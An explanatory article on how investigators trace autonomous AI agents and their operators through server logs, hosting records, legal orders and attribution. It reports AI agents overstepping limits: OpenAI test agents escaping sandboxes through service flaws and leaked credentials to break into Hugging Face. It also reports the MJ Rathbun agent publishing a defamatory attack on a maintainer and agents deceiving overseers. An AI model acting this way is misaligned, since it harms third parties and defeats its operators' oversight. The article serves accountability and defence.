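# Tracing an Autonomous AI Agent on Rented Anonymous Servers

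## How investigators get from a network address to an operator

Tracing an AI agent means finding the computers it runs on and the people responsible for it. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, so it can take many actions, such as reading a page, writing a program, running it and checking the result, without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that started it and could, in principle, stop it. The operator is usually known, because the agent runs on a company's own machines or under a customer's real name. Tracing is harder when an agent does damage from a server rented without a real name.

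In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a cybersecurity exercise, according to Scientific American. The testers knew whose agents they were because they had started them, but an outsider affected by the agents' actions would have had little more than an IP address, the number other computers use to reach a machine or network on the internet.

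### Servers, accounts and models

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers. Hosting providers, including the large cloud companies, rent out their servers by the hour or month. The customer usually gets a virtual machine, a share of a physical computer that behaves like a whole one, and controls it remotely. To rent it, the customer opens an account with an email address, a password, a payment method and whatever proof of identity the provider asks for. The provider then gives the machine an IP address from a block it holds.

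An agent consists of a model, which chooses each action, and an ordinary program, which runs the loop and uses the tools. The two may run in different places. If an AI company serves the model, the program sends that company a request at every turn, and the company has a customer account, a payment record and often the text of the requests. An open-weight model leaves no such trail, because anyone can download it and run it without a company serving it. Police have started to take an interest in AI companies' records. The *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), a yearly study by Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, reports that 8% of surveyed officers named AI platforms among the online services most relevant to their investigations in 2024, up from none the year before.

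An investigator has four questions to answer about such an agent:

- Which machine is running it?
- Whose account is that machine on?
- Who is the operator?
- Do other copies exist?

Investigators need to identify the machine running the agent, the account holder and the operator, and to find any copies of the agent. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the next. The machine that contacted the victim may only be relaying traffic for another. The account may belong to a reseller or to someone whose password was stolen, and even an honest account holder may have lent the server to a friend. Copies are the hardest question because ruling them out means proving a negative. A disk may hold passwords for other servers, and the account may show other machines, but a clean disk does not rule out a copy on a server paid for elsewhere. A host can switch off one machine without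 knowing who the operator is, but nobody can say the agent is gone without knowing whether copies remain.

How much investigators can learn about the operator depends on the kind of agent. Some agents have an operator who is hiding. In these cases the trace ends at a person, and investigators face the same obstacles as in ordinary cybercrime: false names, stolen cards and borrowed connections.

Other agents slip out of a company's control, for example during a test, and reach machines the company never meant them to touch. The company may simply not have noticed, rather than be hiding anything. Its own logs are then the best evidence. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator's list of agents overstepping their instructions, gives some ground for optimism. In 25 of the incidents the agent both overreached and deceived, but in none of those did it effectively disable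 monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs. The list is biased, though, because an agent that had wiped its traces well would be much less likely to appear on it.

Finally, some agents may have no current operator. The operator may have died, lost the passwords or walked away, or the agent may have copied itself to servers that no person controls. Much of the writing on this possibility still consists of hypothetical scenarios. For example, *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* compares several fictional accounts of AIs replicating freely over the cloud, without trying to pick the most plausible. Investigators can still look for the person who started such an agent, but finding them may not stop it.

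AI safety researchers also use the term "rogue deployment", which Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced for a model running without its safety measures. The term does not specify who, if anyone, is in charge, so investigators cannot use it to determine which kind of agent they are dealing with. They cannot determine this from the traffic at the victim's end either, and the trace starts the same way for every kind.

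### The steps of an ordinary trace

Suppose an agent breaks into a small firm's web server. The server logs every connection, including the IP address at the other end. That address used to be enough to identify one customer. In February 2011, however, the global pool of unused addresses of the older and still common type ran out, and internet access companies had to put many customers behind a single address. *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011) therefore advised server owners to also record the source port, a second number that separates simultaneous connections from the same address, and the time, accurate to the second. Some address-sharing equipment gives a port to a new customer almost at once, so a clock that runs a minute slow can lead police to the wrong household. The paper recommended universal time over local time because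 a note of the time zone can get lost as a report is passed along.

A rented server often has an address to itself, so a missing port number may not matter at this stage. It matters later if the trail leads to a home or mobile connection, where several customers may share an address. The firm needs no legal order to read its own log. It can mostly decide how long to keep the log, and a small firm may keep it until the disk fills up.

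The investigator next looks up the address in a public registry. Five regional organisations hand out blocks of IP addresses and publish who holds each block, along with a contact for complaints. The lookup is free, takes seconds and requires no legal authority. It gives the name of a company, usually the hosting provider, but not the name of the customer. If the holder has leased the block to a smaller firm that resells servers, the investigator has to approach that firm too before reaching the customer's account. The registry shows the current holder, so for an old log entry the investigator has to find out who held the block when the entry was recorded.

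Investigators then ask the hosting provider to preserve the data it holds. Speed matters most at this step, because a customer can delete a virtual machine in moments and the provider may soon reuse the space. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, a government body can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days without involving a judge, and for another 90 if it renews the request. The EU equivalent, the European Preservation Order, lasts 60 days and can be extended once by 30, according to HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today*. A private victim can ask a provider to preserve data but cannot compel it to under these rules.

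Under the EU regulation, a preservation order doesn't cover data that a running agent generates after the order arrives. The regulation's text on EU Monitor defines electronic evidence as data the provider has stored by that time, so investigators who want to watch the agent live need other powers.

With the records safe, investigators ask to see them. American law sets a different hurdle for each type of record:

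| What investigators want | What they need under US law |
|---|---|
| Customer's name and address, session times, assigned network address, means and source of payment | A subpoena, which requires no judge's prior approval |
| Other records about the customer, such as more detailed activity logs | A court order, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
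| Contents of the machine, such as the agent's instructions and the model's files | Normally a warrant; the statute's weaker routes involve notifying the customer |

The same part of the U.S. Code lets a provider voluntarily disclose customer records, but not the contents of communications, to anyone outside government, so a willing host can help a victim or an AI company without a court order. The host may also disclose the records to the government if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

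Login records are often more useful than the name on the account, because a false name is easy to give but every login comes from some address. Officers surveyed by Europol and Eurojust ranked connection logs, telephone numbers and the IP address used at registration as the most important data for their investigations. To trace a login address, however, the investigator has to repeat the process, with a new registry lookup and a request to another company. If the operator connected through a residential proxy, a service that routes traffic through home internet connections, the address leads to a household that may know nothing about the login.

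By then the records may be gone. The United States has no general rule that makes hosting providers keep login records, so companies decide how long to keep them based on their billing and security needs, often weeks or months. The EU has had no common rule since its highest court struck down its data retention directive in 2014 (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026, *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*). Some member states impose no duty at all, while Italy in effect requires communications companies to keep traffic data for 72 months in certain serious cases.

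Several governments want more data retained. Germany's coalition agreement provides for storing IP address assignments for several months, with port numbers where identification requires them, according to heise online's *Data Retention*. A reply in a Council of the EU document lists domain and hosting providers first among the other services where retention would be particularly necessary. Retention by these providers would fill the gap that matters most for a rented server. But the evidence for it is thinner than one might expect. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a 2020 study for the European Commission in which police could not supply reliable figures on how often such data decided a case.

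The evidence that data goes missing is better. Of the judicial authorities that Europol and Eurojust surveyed, 41% had asked a provider abroad for data in 2024 and found it already gone, 16% had asked without running into this problem, and 43% had made no such requests. About seven in ten of those who asked therefore had the problem at least once. The survey drew only 63 responses from EU authorities, so the exact share deserves little weight.

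The payment record tends to last longer. In the United States, investigators can use the same subpoena to get the customer's name and their card or bank account number from the hosting provider. The bank can then identify the account holder, because banks must verify a customer's identity before providing a service, a process called a know-your-customer check. Anti-money-laundering rules in the US and the EU generally require banks to keep the results for five years after the customer leaves. Most hosting providers have no comparable duty. If the operator used a stolen card, the account won't identify them, and cryptocurrency payments require a different method of tracing.

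### Asking another country

Each of these steps takes longer when the company is abroad. The traditional method is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence through its own courts and police. The European Commission's *E-evidence* page puts the average at 10 months. The American preservation period lasts only about six months, even with its extension, so an investigator who follows the ordinary procedure correctly can still lose the records unless American authorities obtain their own order in the meantime. At the Commission's average, a trace that had to cross three borders one after another would take two and a half years. In the Europol and Eurojust survey, 73% of the judicial authorities listed slowness among their main problems with requests to non-EU countries.

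Investigators avoid the procedure when they can. More than half of the officers in the survey said they mostly wrote to foreign companies directly and relied on voluntary cooperation. Europol and Eurojust report that 76% of such requests from the EU succeeded in 2024, the highest rate since the series began. That figure comes from the published reports of eight consumer platforms, and Google and Meta received 82% of the requests. It is a poor guide to how a small server-rental firm would respond, and it does not apply to hosts that refuse requests as a matter of business.

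Since 18 August 2026, judicial authorities in the EU have been able to send a European Production Order directly to a provider's representative in another member state. The provider has 10 days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover domain name and IP numbering services and certain cloud services, according to CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* (2026). They also create a category of data suited to tracing, which eucrim's *E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published* describes as data requested solely to identify a user. According to HaystackID, a prosecutor can order such data for any criminal offence, while orders for other traffic data and for content require a judge and, as a rule, a more serious crime. A provider that ignores an order risks a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

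In principle, this removes most of the delay for a server in, say, Frankfurt, but only 11 of the 27 member states had adopted the accompanying national legislation by late July, according to the count HaystackID cites. The Netherlands, home to many of Europe's data centres, had not finished doing so, according to Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force*. The regulation also covers American providers with European customers, but American law generally forbids them to give the contents of communications to foreign authorities, and the EU and the United States have yet to conclude an agreement on this.

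The European orders are also available only for criminal proceedings, and the American court order requires a criminal investigation. Running an agent on a rented server is not in itself a crime. If an agent is found running somewhere unexpected but pays its bills and has not broken into any systems, investigators may have no legal way to make the host name its customer. Such a case would not count as an emergency under the EU rules, which require an imminent threat to life, safety or critical infrastructure.

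### How sure an investigator can be

Even a complete set of records leaves room for doubt about who did what. The standard treatment is Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014). They argue that attribution, meaning establishing with a stated degree of confidence who or what is behind an activity, is a matter of degree, contrary to the common view that it is a technical problem investigators either solve or fail to solve. They describe three levels of analysis. Technical analysts work out how an intrusion happened, operational analysts ask what kind of attacker it was and how the attack fitted together, and leaders at the strategic level decide who was responsible and why. Confidence usually falls from one level to the next, because investigators can learn from log files how somebody got in but rarely why. Rid and Buchanan therefore want investigators to report conclusions in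 the graded language of intelligence estimates and to state what they don't know.

"Attributing Cyber Attacks", by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, notes that when an attacker rents a server, investigators may get more registration and log information than they would otherwise have, because a service provider stands between the attacker and the server. The paper also emphasizes intruders' mistakes, since a single one can be enough to expose them. In one of its examples, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike started from an online nickname, used registration data to connect it to a man named Chen Ping, and then found his photo album, where details in the pictures led to a Chinese military building in Shanghai. The paper also argues that attribution gets worse when investigators have less money, skill or time, and when the adversary is more careful.

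Rid and Buchanan thought that only states could attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty, because only states can add intercepted calls and human sources to the technical evidence. But a government that accuses a rival on secret evidence asks others for a good deal of trust, and some scholars of internet governance have since called for an international attribution body instead. Game theorists have added that a victim who knows the culprit but has no workable way to punish it can be better off tolerating the attack.

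Rid and Buchanan could not have anticipated AI agents, and some of their best clues are human habits. For example, American prosecutors noted that one group of Chinese military hackers switched off parts of their infrastructure at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. An agent doesn't need such breaks, and the style of its messages may reflect the model more than the operator. The operator may still log in during office hours, which gives investigators another reason to get the login records. A more fundamental problem is that Rid and Buchanan assume the goal is to identify an organisation or a government. If nobody runs the agent, investigators could find neither even if they made no mistakes.

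Long traces often fail because every link must hold, so investigators try to follow several routes at once. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a route to the operator has five links: the log line is usable, the host answers, the login records still exist, the foreign authority replies in time, and the payment leads to a real person. If each link holds with probability 0.8, the route succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If there are three such routes, through the hosting account, the company serving the model and the payment, and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.33)³, or about 70%.

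Real routes are not independent, partly because they share links. If all three depend on the same host answering, and only the other four links are separate, the 70% drops to about 64%. Delays can also affect several routes at once. If an intrusion goes unnoticed for a month, investigators may lose the login records at several companies.

The operator's care matters more than either. Someone who pays with a stolen card is also likely to hide the address from which they log in. Suppose that half of all operators are careless, so that each link holds with probability 0.95, and half are careful, so that each holds with probability 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but investigators with three routes will find a careless operator about 99% of the time and a careful one about 31% of the time. Solved cases will therefore include far more careless operators than careful ones, and a success rate based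 on careless operators will overstate the chance of finding careful ones.

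## MJ Rathbun, the agent whose operator nobody could name

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The story went viral and several people examined the agent's activity, but nobody identified the person running it, who eventually came forward voluntarily without giving a name.

The programmer was Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language that has about 130 million downloads a month. Its maintainers accept new code only if a human who understands it is involved. Rathbun's account on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share and discuss their code, submitted a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh turned it down. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then searched the web for his past work and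 personal details and wrote a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The 1,100-word post presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects.

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to tools and runs on the user's own machine. A text file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and both the user and the agent can edit it. Users can set up an agent without registering, and Shambaugh concluded that finding out whose computer one runs on is impossible in practice. That fairly described his own position, since he had only public information. He mentions no subpoena or police request, so the case does not show what the legal steps of an ordinary trace would have produced.

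### What 59 hours of activity could show

Rathbun's public actions on GitHub were all timestamped. After Shambaugh asked for help with the forensics, Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to collect the times, and Shambaugh put together a fuller set. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours into that period.

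One person could hardly have kept this up, so the record is good evidence that software was doing the work. Shambaugh also took it as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, which is a stronger claim. The GitHub record would look the same whether the agent wrote the attack unprompted or after a one-line instruction, because the operator's messages went through a private channel. Willison (2026), in a commentary also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, pointed out that an operator can easily prompt an agent to do this sort of thing while staying in full control.

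Shambaugh also plotted Rathbun's activity by hour of the day, which can give clues to where an operator lives. He learned little from this because much of the activity was a response to other people, so the plot mostly reflected when American users were awake.

The agent's own comments were no better as evidence. In one, it referred to guidance from "MJ", who had supposedly deployed it, but gave its own user account as MJ's. Taken literally, this meant that the agent had no operator. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight.

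### The operator comes forward

Shambaugh had publicly asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they liked. Six days after the attack, the operator responded with a statement on Rathbun's own blog. Posting there showed that the author controlled the blog, but it didn't establish their identity.

The operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They said they had sent it messages of five to ten words, had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it went up. When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it to act more professionally. They apologised to Shambaugh, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes, but did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the post.

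Shambaugh then estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He cited the speed of the research and writing, the apology, and differences in style between the operator's text and the agent's as evidence that the agent acted alone. He also gave reasons for doubt: the operator was anonymous, could have invented the whole account, and had been able to message the agent throughout the 59 hours. These odds are one person's judgement. A log of the messages between the operator and the agent would improve them, but it never became public.

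Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the GitHub account went quiet. The same agent could still be running elsewhere under another name. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them because he did not want a witch hunt. A determined investigator might therefore have learned more about the operator than the public did.

### What GitHub, the host and the model providers could have known

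GitHub was in the best position to act. It hosted both the account and the blog, so it could have suspended them. Like most online services, it would ordinarily also have had the email address used to register and the IP addresses the agent connected from.

The operator said the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, but not whether they rented it or ran it at home. If they rented it, the hosting company would have had its usual customer records. If they ran it at home, the IP address would have belonged to their home internet provider, and finding their real name may well have been easier. Either company could have seen that the machine was contacting GitHub and several AI companies, but encryption would normally have hidden what it was sending them.

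Each model provider could have seen only part of the content. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenClaw keeps the agent's memory and its connections to other services on the user's device and sends the model only what it needs for each task, so the user can switch models with a one-line command. Rathbun's operator said they switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. One provider might have seen the agent fixing a bug and another might have seen it reading about Shambaugh, and neither request would have looked alarming by itself.

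Using several providers scatters the evidence among them. The provider whose model drafted the attack would have received the instructions sent with that request, quite possibly including any recent message from the operator, so its records might have settled the question that the GitHub data left open. An investigator who didn't know which provider that was might have to ask each one to search its records for the text of the post, and the search would succeed only if the right provider had kept them. The only complete record would have been on the operator's own machine.

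### When a model provider does the tracing

A provider can also start an investigation itself, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected attackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had breached a handful.

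Shambaugh had tried to trace the operator from the agent's published work, whereas Anthropic started from the accounts and worked outwards to the victims. Anthropic also had the requests themselves, so it could estimate how much of the work people had done, which Shambaugh could only guess at for Rathbun. It put the AI's share of the tactical work at 80 to 90%, at a peak rate of several operations per second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

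But even a single provider can take a while to notice what its customers are doing. The attackers claimed to be testing security for legitimate firms and split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic detected them only because the activity was sustained. It could see only their use of Claude, and people banned from Claude can switch to another model. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report does not include the evidence, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

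Anthropic revealed more about its methods in a later case. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused three AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. It linked the accounts to the labs through IP addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers.

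Sharing information like this is the natural response to an operator who spreads an agent's work across providers, but it would be harder with an agent like Rathbun. One agent fixing bugs gives companies much less to match than the labs' campaigns did. Even the smallest campaign involved more than 150,000 exchanges, with shared payment methods and synchronised traffic across accounts. Large operations can also be resilient, as Anthropic found with one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

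Providers now do this work routinely. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigators to find and ban 832 accounts for cyber misuse. However, a banned account may belong to a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who stole AI API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to a provider, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The customer details on that account would have led investigators to a company the attackers had stolen from. But one of the attackers also exposed the IP address of their own server, the kind of mistake that Rid and Buchanan consider so valuable.

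Investigators lose most of this evidence when the operator runs an open-weight model. In March 2026, after Anthropic limited some subscribers' use of Claude in tools like OpenClaw, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) offered users two ways to keep their agents going, either using an open model served by a company or running one on their own hardware. A company that serves the model still has a customer account and can cut the agent off. When operators run the model themselves, no model provider can search for the text of a post, notice a suspicious pattern or ban anybody. If they run it on a rented server, the host can see how much computing they use, but normally not what the model is writing.

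Outside services keep their records no matter which model an agent uses. GitHub would have had the same information about Rathbun even if an open-weight model had written every word.

### Telling agents from people

Shambaugh saw a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent, which was already a familiar problem. Moltbook, a discussion forum meant only for AI agents, had opened on 28 January 2026 and become famous for posts in which agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness and found a religion. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, then discovered that anyone could read and change the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple program, and people could post as "agents" because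 the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI. Until Moltbook fixed the fault, outsiders could also take over any agent's account, so the name on a post was weak evidence even of which agent had written it.

The database linked agents to their owners' email addresses and accounts on the social network X, information an investigator would want. But Shambaugh notes that people could join with an unverified X account, so the link might lead only to another false name.

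In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate autonomous agents from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. OpenClaw agents on Moltbook wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and a person who prompts an agent in between disturbs the pattern. Li therefore calculated each account's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3.

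Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The 54.8% is a share of accounts, and it can include real agents whose owners sometimes told them to post. Shambaugh misreads the study in citing it as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots.

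The main support for Li's method comes from a 44-hour shutdown after the security breach, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, as one would expect if their owners were more closely involved. This evidence is indirect, since an attentive owner may not have prompted any particular post. Li also checked the posts for signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, and found no significant association between those signs and the accounts' rhythms.

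The method would probably not have settled the Rathbun case. Li excluded comments because they are reactions to other people, and much of Rathbun's GitHub activity was of that kind. A single instruction to retaliate would also barely change the rhythm of a 59-hour session.

Timing may be more useful for finding linked accounts. Li identified four Moltbook accounts that produced 32% of all comments and coordinated their posts to within a second, which suggests a common operator. An investigator could search for similar patterns to find copies of an agent, although copies that act independently may not show them.

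### Giving agents an identity

Many of these difficulties would shrink if agents carried identification. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested unique identifiers that would link an action to an agent, its user and the companies that developed and deployed it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed this idea. They proposed an ID for each instance of a system, roughly one user's session, because a model's name is little help when millions of people use the same model. The ID would combine a unique code with other information, such as the instance's past incidents. If an instance created others, their IDs could link back to it, which would help investigators find copies. The ID could also contain the user's identity, which only government authorities could access.

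Others need to be able to check that an ID is genuine. Chan and colleagues consider three kinds of attack: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in someone else's name, and attaching a real ID to the wrong agent. They argue that existing technology, such as encrypted connections and digital signatures, could provide much of the protection.

Some agents already sign their requests to websites. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists an OpenAI agent that does this using a system called Web Bot Auth. OpenAI publishes a public key, and a website uses it to check a signature that only the holder of the matching secret key could have made. Cloudflare classes the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning end users can control it. A valid signature shows the request came from OpenAI's agent but not which user was behind it, so a website would still have to ask OpenAI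 who it was.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss making that last connection through identity binding, in which somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent. They compare it to a car's licence plate and suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the name hidden from the public. The scheme needs a person or company to name, which may be a problem for agents that pay their own bills.

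Someone who runs an agent's software themselves, as Rathbun's operator did, can leave out the ID, so only cooperative agents might carry one. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues reply that services can give operators a reason to include an ID. A payment service could limit how quickly agents without one can make transactions, and websites could let agents with one skip the tests that keep bots out. Agents without an ID could still use services. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, became normal in a similar way, without central enforcement, because browsers, search engines and other organisations promoted it.

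This is a good reply for agents that present themselves as agents. But an agent without an ID can also pose as a person, and Moltbook couldn't tell the two apart. To prevent this, services would have to restrict everyone who couldn't prove they were human, which would take some privacy away from ordinary users.

An ID might well have worked for Rathbun, because the agent did not hide that it was an AI and its operator eventually answered a public appeal. The operator might have accepted an ID that kept their name private, and GitHub could then have contacted them on the first day. An ID would also help with an agent that had slipped out of a company's control without the company noticing. Shambaugh wants to go further, with rules that make operators liable for their agents and require platforms to enforce identification. Platforms could apply such rules to agents they recognise, but the authorities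 would have to find an operator who ignored the rules before they could impose a penalty.

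## How OpenAI's agents were identified after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face soon locked them out, but for another week nobody knew whose agents they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which had been running them in an internal test and did not know they had attacked anyone. Identifying them depended partly on luck, even though this was in some ways an easy case. OpenAI was not hiding, and both companies kept detailed records and were willing to talk to each other.

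### Twelve days in July

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and left off some of the safeguards it applies when customers use its models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in an internal service for installing software, used login credentials that other people had left exposed online, and entered Hugging Face's systems through a third party's machine.

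Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The security expert Schneier (2026) quotes the company's timeline at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The first of these actions dates from the early hours of Thursday 9 July, before the agents got inside Hugging Face, and the last from the afternoon of Monday 13 July. The agents were busiest on Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions (44% of the total), according to the daily count in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

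On 13 July Hugging Face locked the agents out. It also asked Modal, the cloud company where the third party rented its machine, to do the same, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Neither step required knowing who the operator was. But OpenAI had not stopped its tests, and its agents kept attacking OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July.

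Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous agent system but named no operator. The company did not know whether the model was open-weight or a hosted one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed. It noticed that the agents seemed to run on software for security research, which was a good clue but left many laboratories, security firms and criminals as possible operators.

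OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the intrusion with the company's own tests. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI, but OpenAI's later report gives 17 July.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the service for installing software. Staff linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test that evening. They had no reason yet to suspect a connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted the company so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the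 intrusion on its systems. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's software service.

On the day the two companies made this connection, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still reported only that an agent was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were behind the intrusion.

The matching credentials were limited evidence because the agents had found some of their credentials on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. OpenAI concluded from the match only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The outside account and the hostname made a coincidence much less likely, and OpenAI could then check its own records.

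The alert of 19 July was a matter of luck, because it came from the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which according to the company played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would not have received that alert and might have gone on believing that it was only a customer of Hugging Face.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June another alert led responders to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity brought down the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. The people leading that response did not know how significant the agents' messages were, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the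 road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had by then used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this sort of behaviour, so the next incident may be harder to catch.

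Finding every version of the model took longer than finding the operator. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models involved. But on 29 July, nine days after identifying itself as the operator, OpenAI found another little-used version in its own systems and shut it down.

### What each party held

| Records | What they showed | What they left open |
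|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's own logs | What the intruder did inside the company, and when | Who was working through the third party's machine |
| Logs from the third party's machine | The agents' commands, and answers they had submitted to a test | Whose agents they were |
| OpenAI's internal records | Which agents took part and how they reasoned | That Hugging Face was investigating the same events |

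The third party was a Modal customer that had published a way for anyone on the internet to run code on its machine. Modal's technology chief said that Modal's own platform had not been compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). An investigator who followed the usual steps and asked Modal for the account holder's name would therefore have found a bystander. An identity check like the one the United States has proposed for cloud customers would have made that name more reliable, but it would not have helped identify the operator.

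The account where the agents stored files also belonged to someone else, whose credentials had leaked. OpenAI counted four outside accounts, each on a different service, that its agents used during the intrusion. They used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read data from the other two.

Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the third party's machine while stopping the attack. It could then match the agents' commands against their effects in its own systems.

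The logs also contained answers submitted to a test. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. These clues suggested that somebody was testing agents. Hugging Face makes this inference in its timeline, but it published the timeline after OpenAI had come forward, so it is poor evidence of what Hugging Face would have concluded by itself.

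A company named in an attacker's logs may be another victim, so the hostname was a less decisive clue at the time than it looks in retrospect. The agents had in fact broken into the service that the hostname belonged to. Wijk and colleagues mention that Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots on 10 July because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a customer, so traffic from its servers would not have been suspicious in itself.

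OpenAI had by far the best evidence, including the agents' messages to one another and transcripts of their actions and reasoning. It could have identified the operator from these records alone, but it had no reason to search them for an attack on Hugging Face until the conversation on 20 July.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI then let outsiders examine some of this evidence. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on its premises for six days between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to give them more complete data. They received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main "message board", a part of the software service where agents had left notes for each other.

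Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. To check how complete their data was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps.

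The board showed that the attack depended little on any person's orders. OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym tasks and told them to use only a specific flaw in each one. The agents then assigned work to each other. One agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. An investigator looking for the person who ordered the attack on Hugging Face would have found nobody, although OpenAI was clearly the operator.

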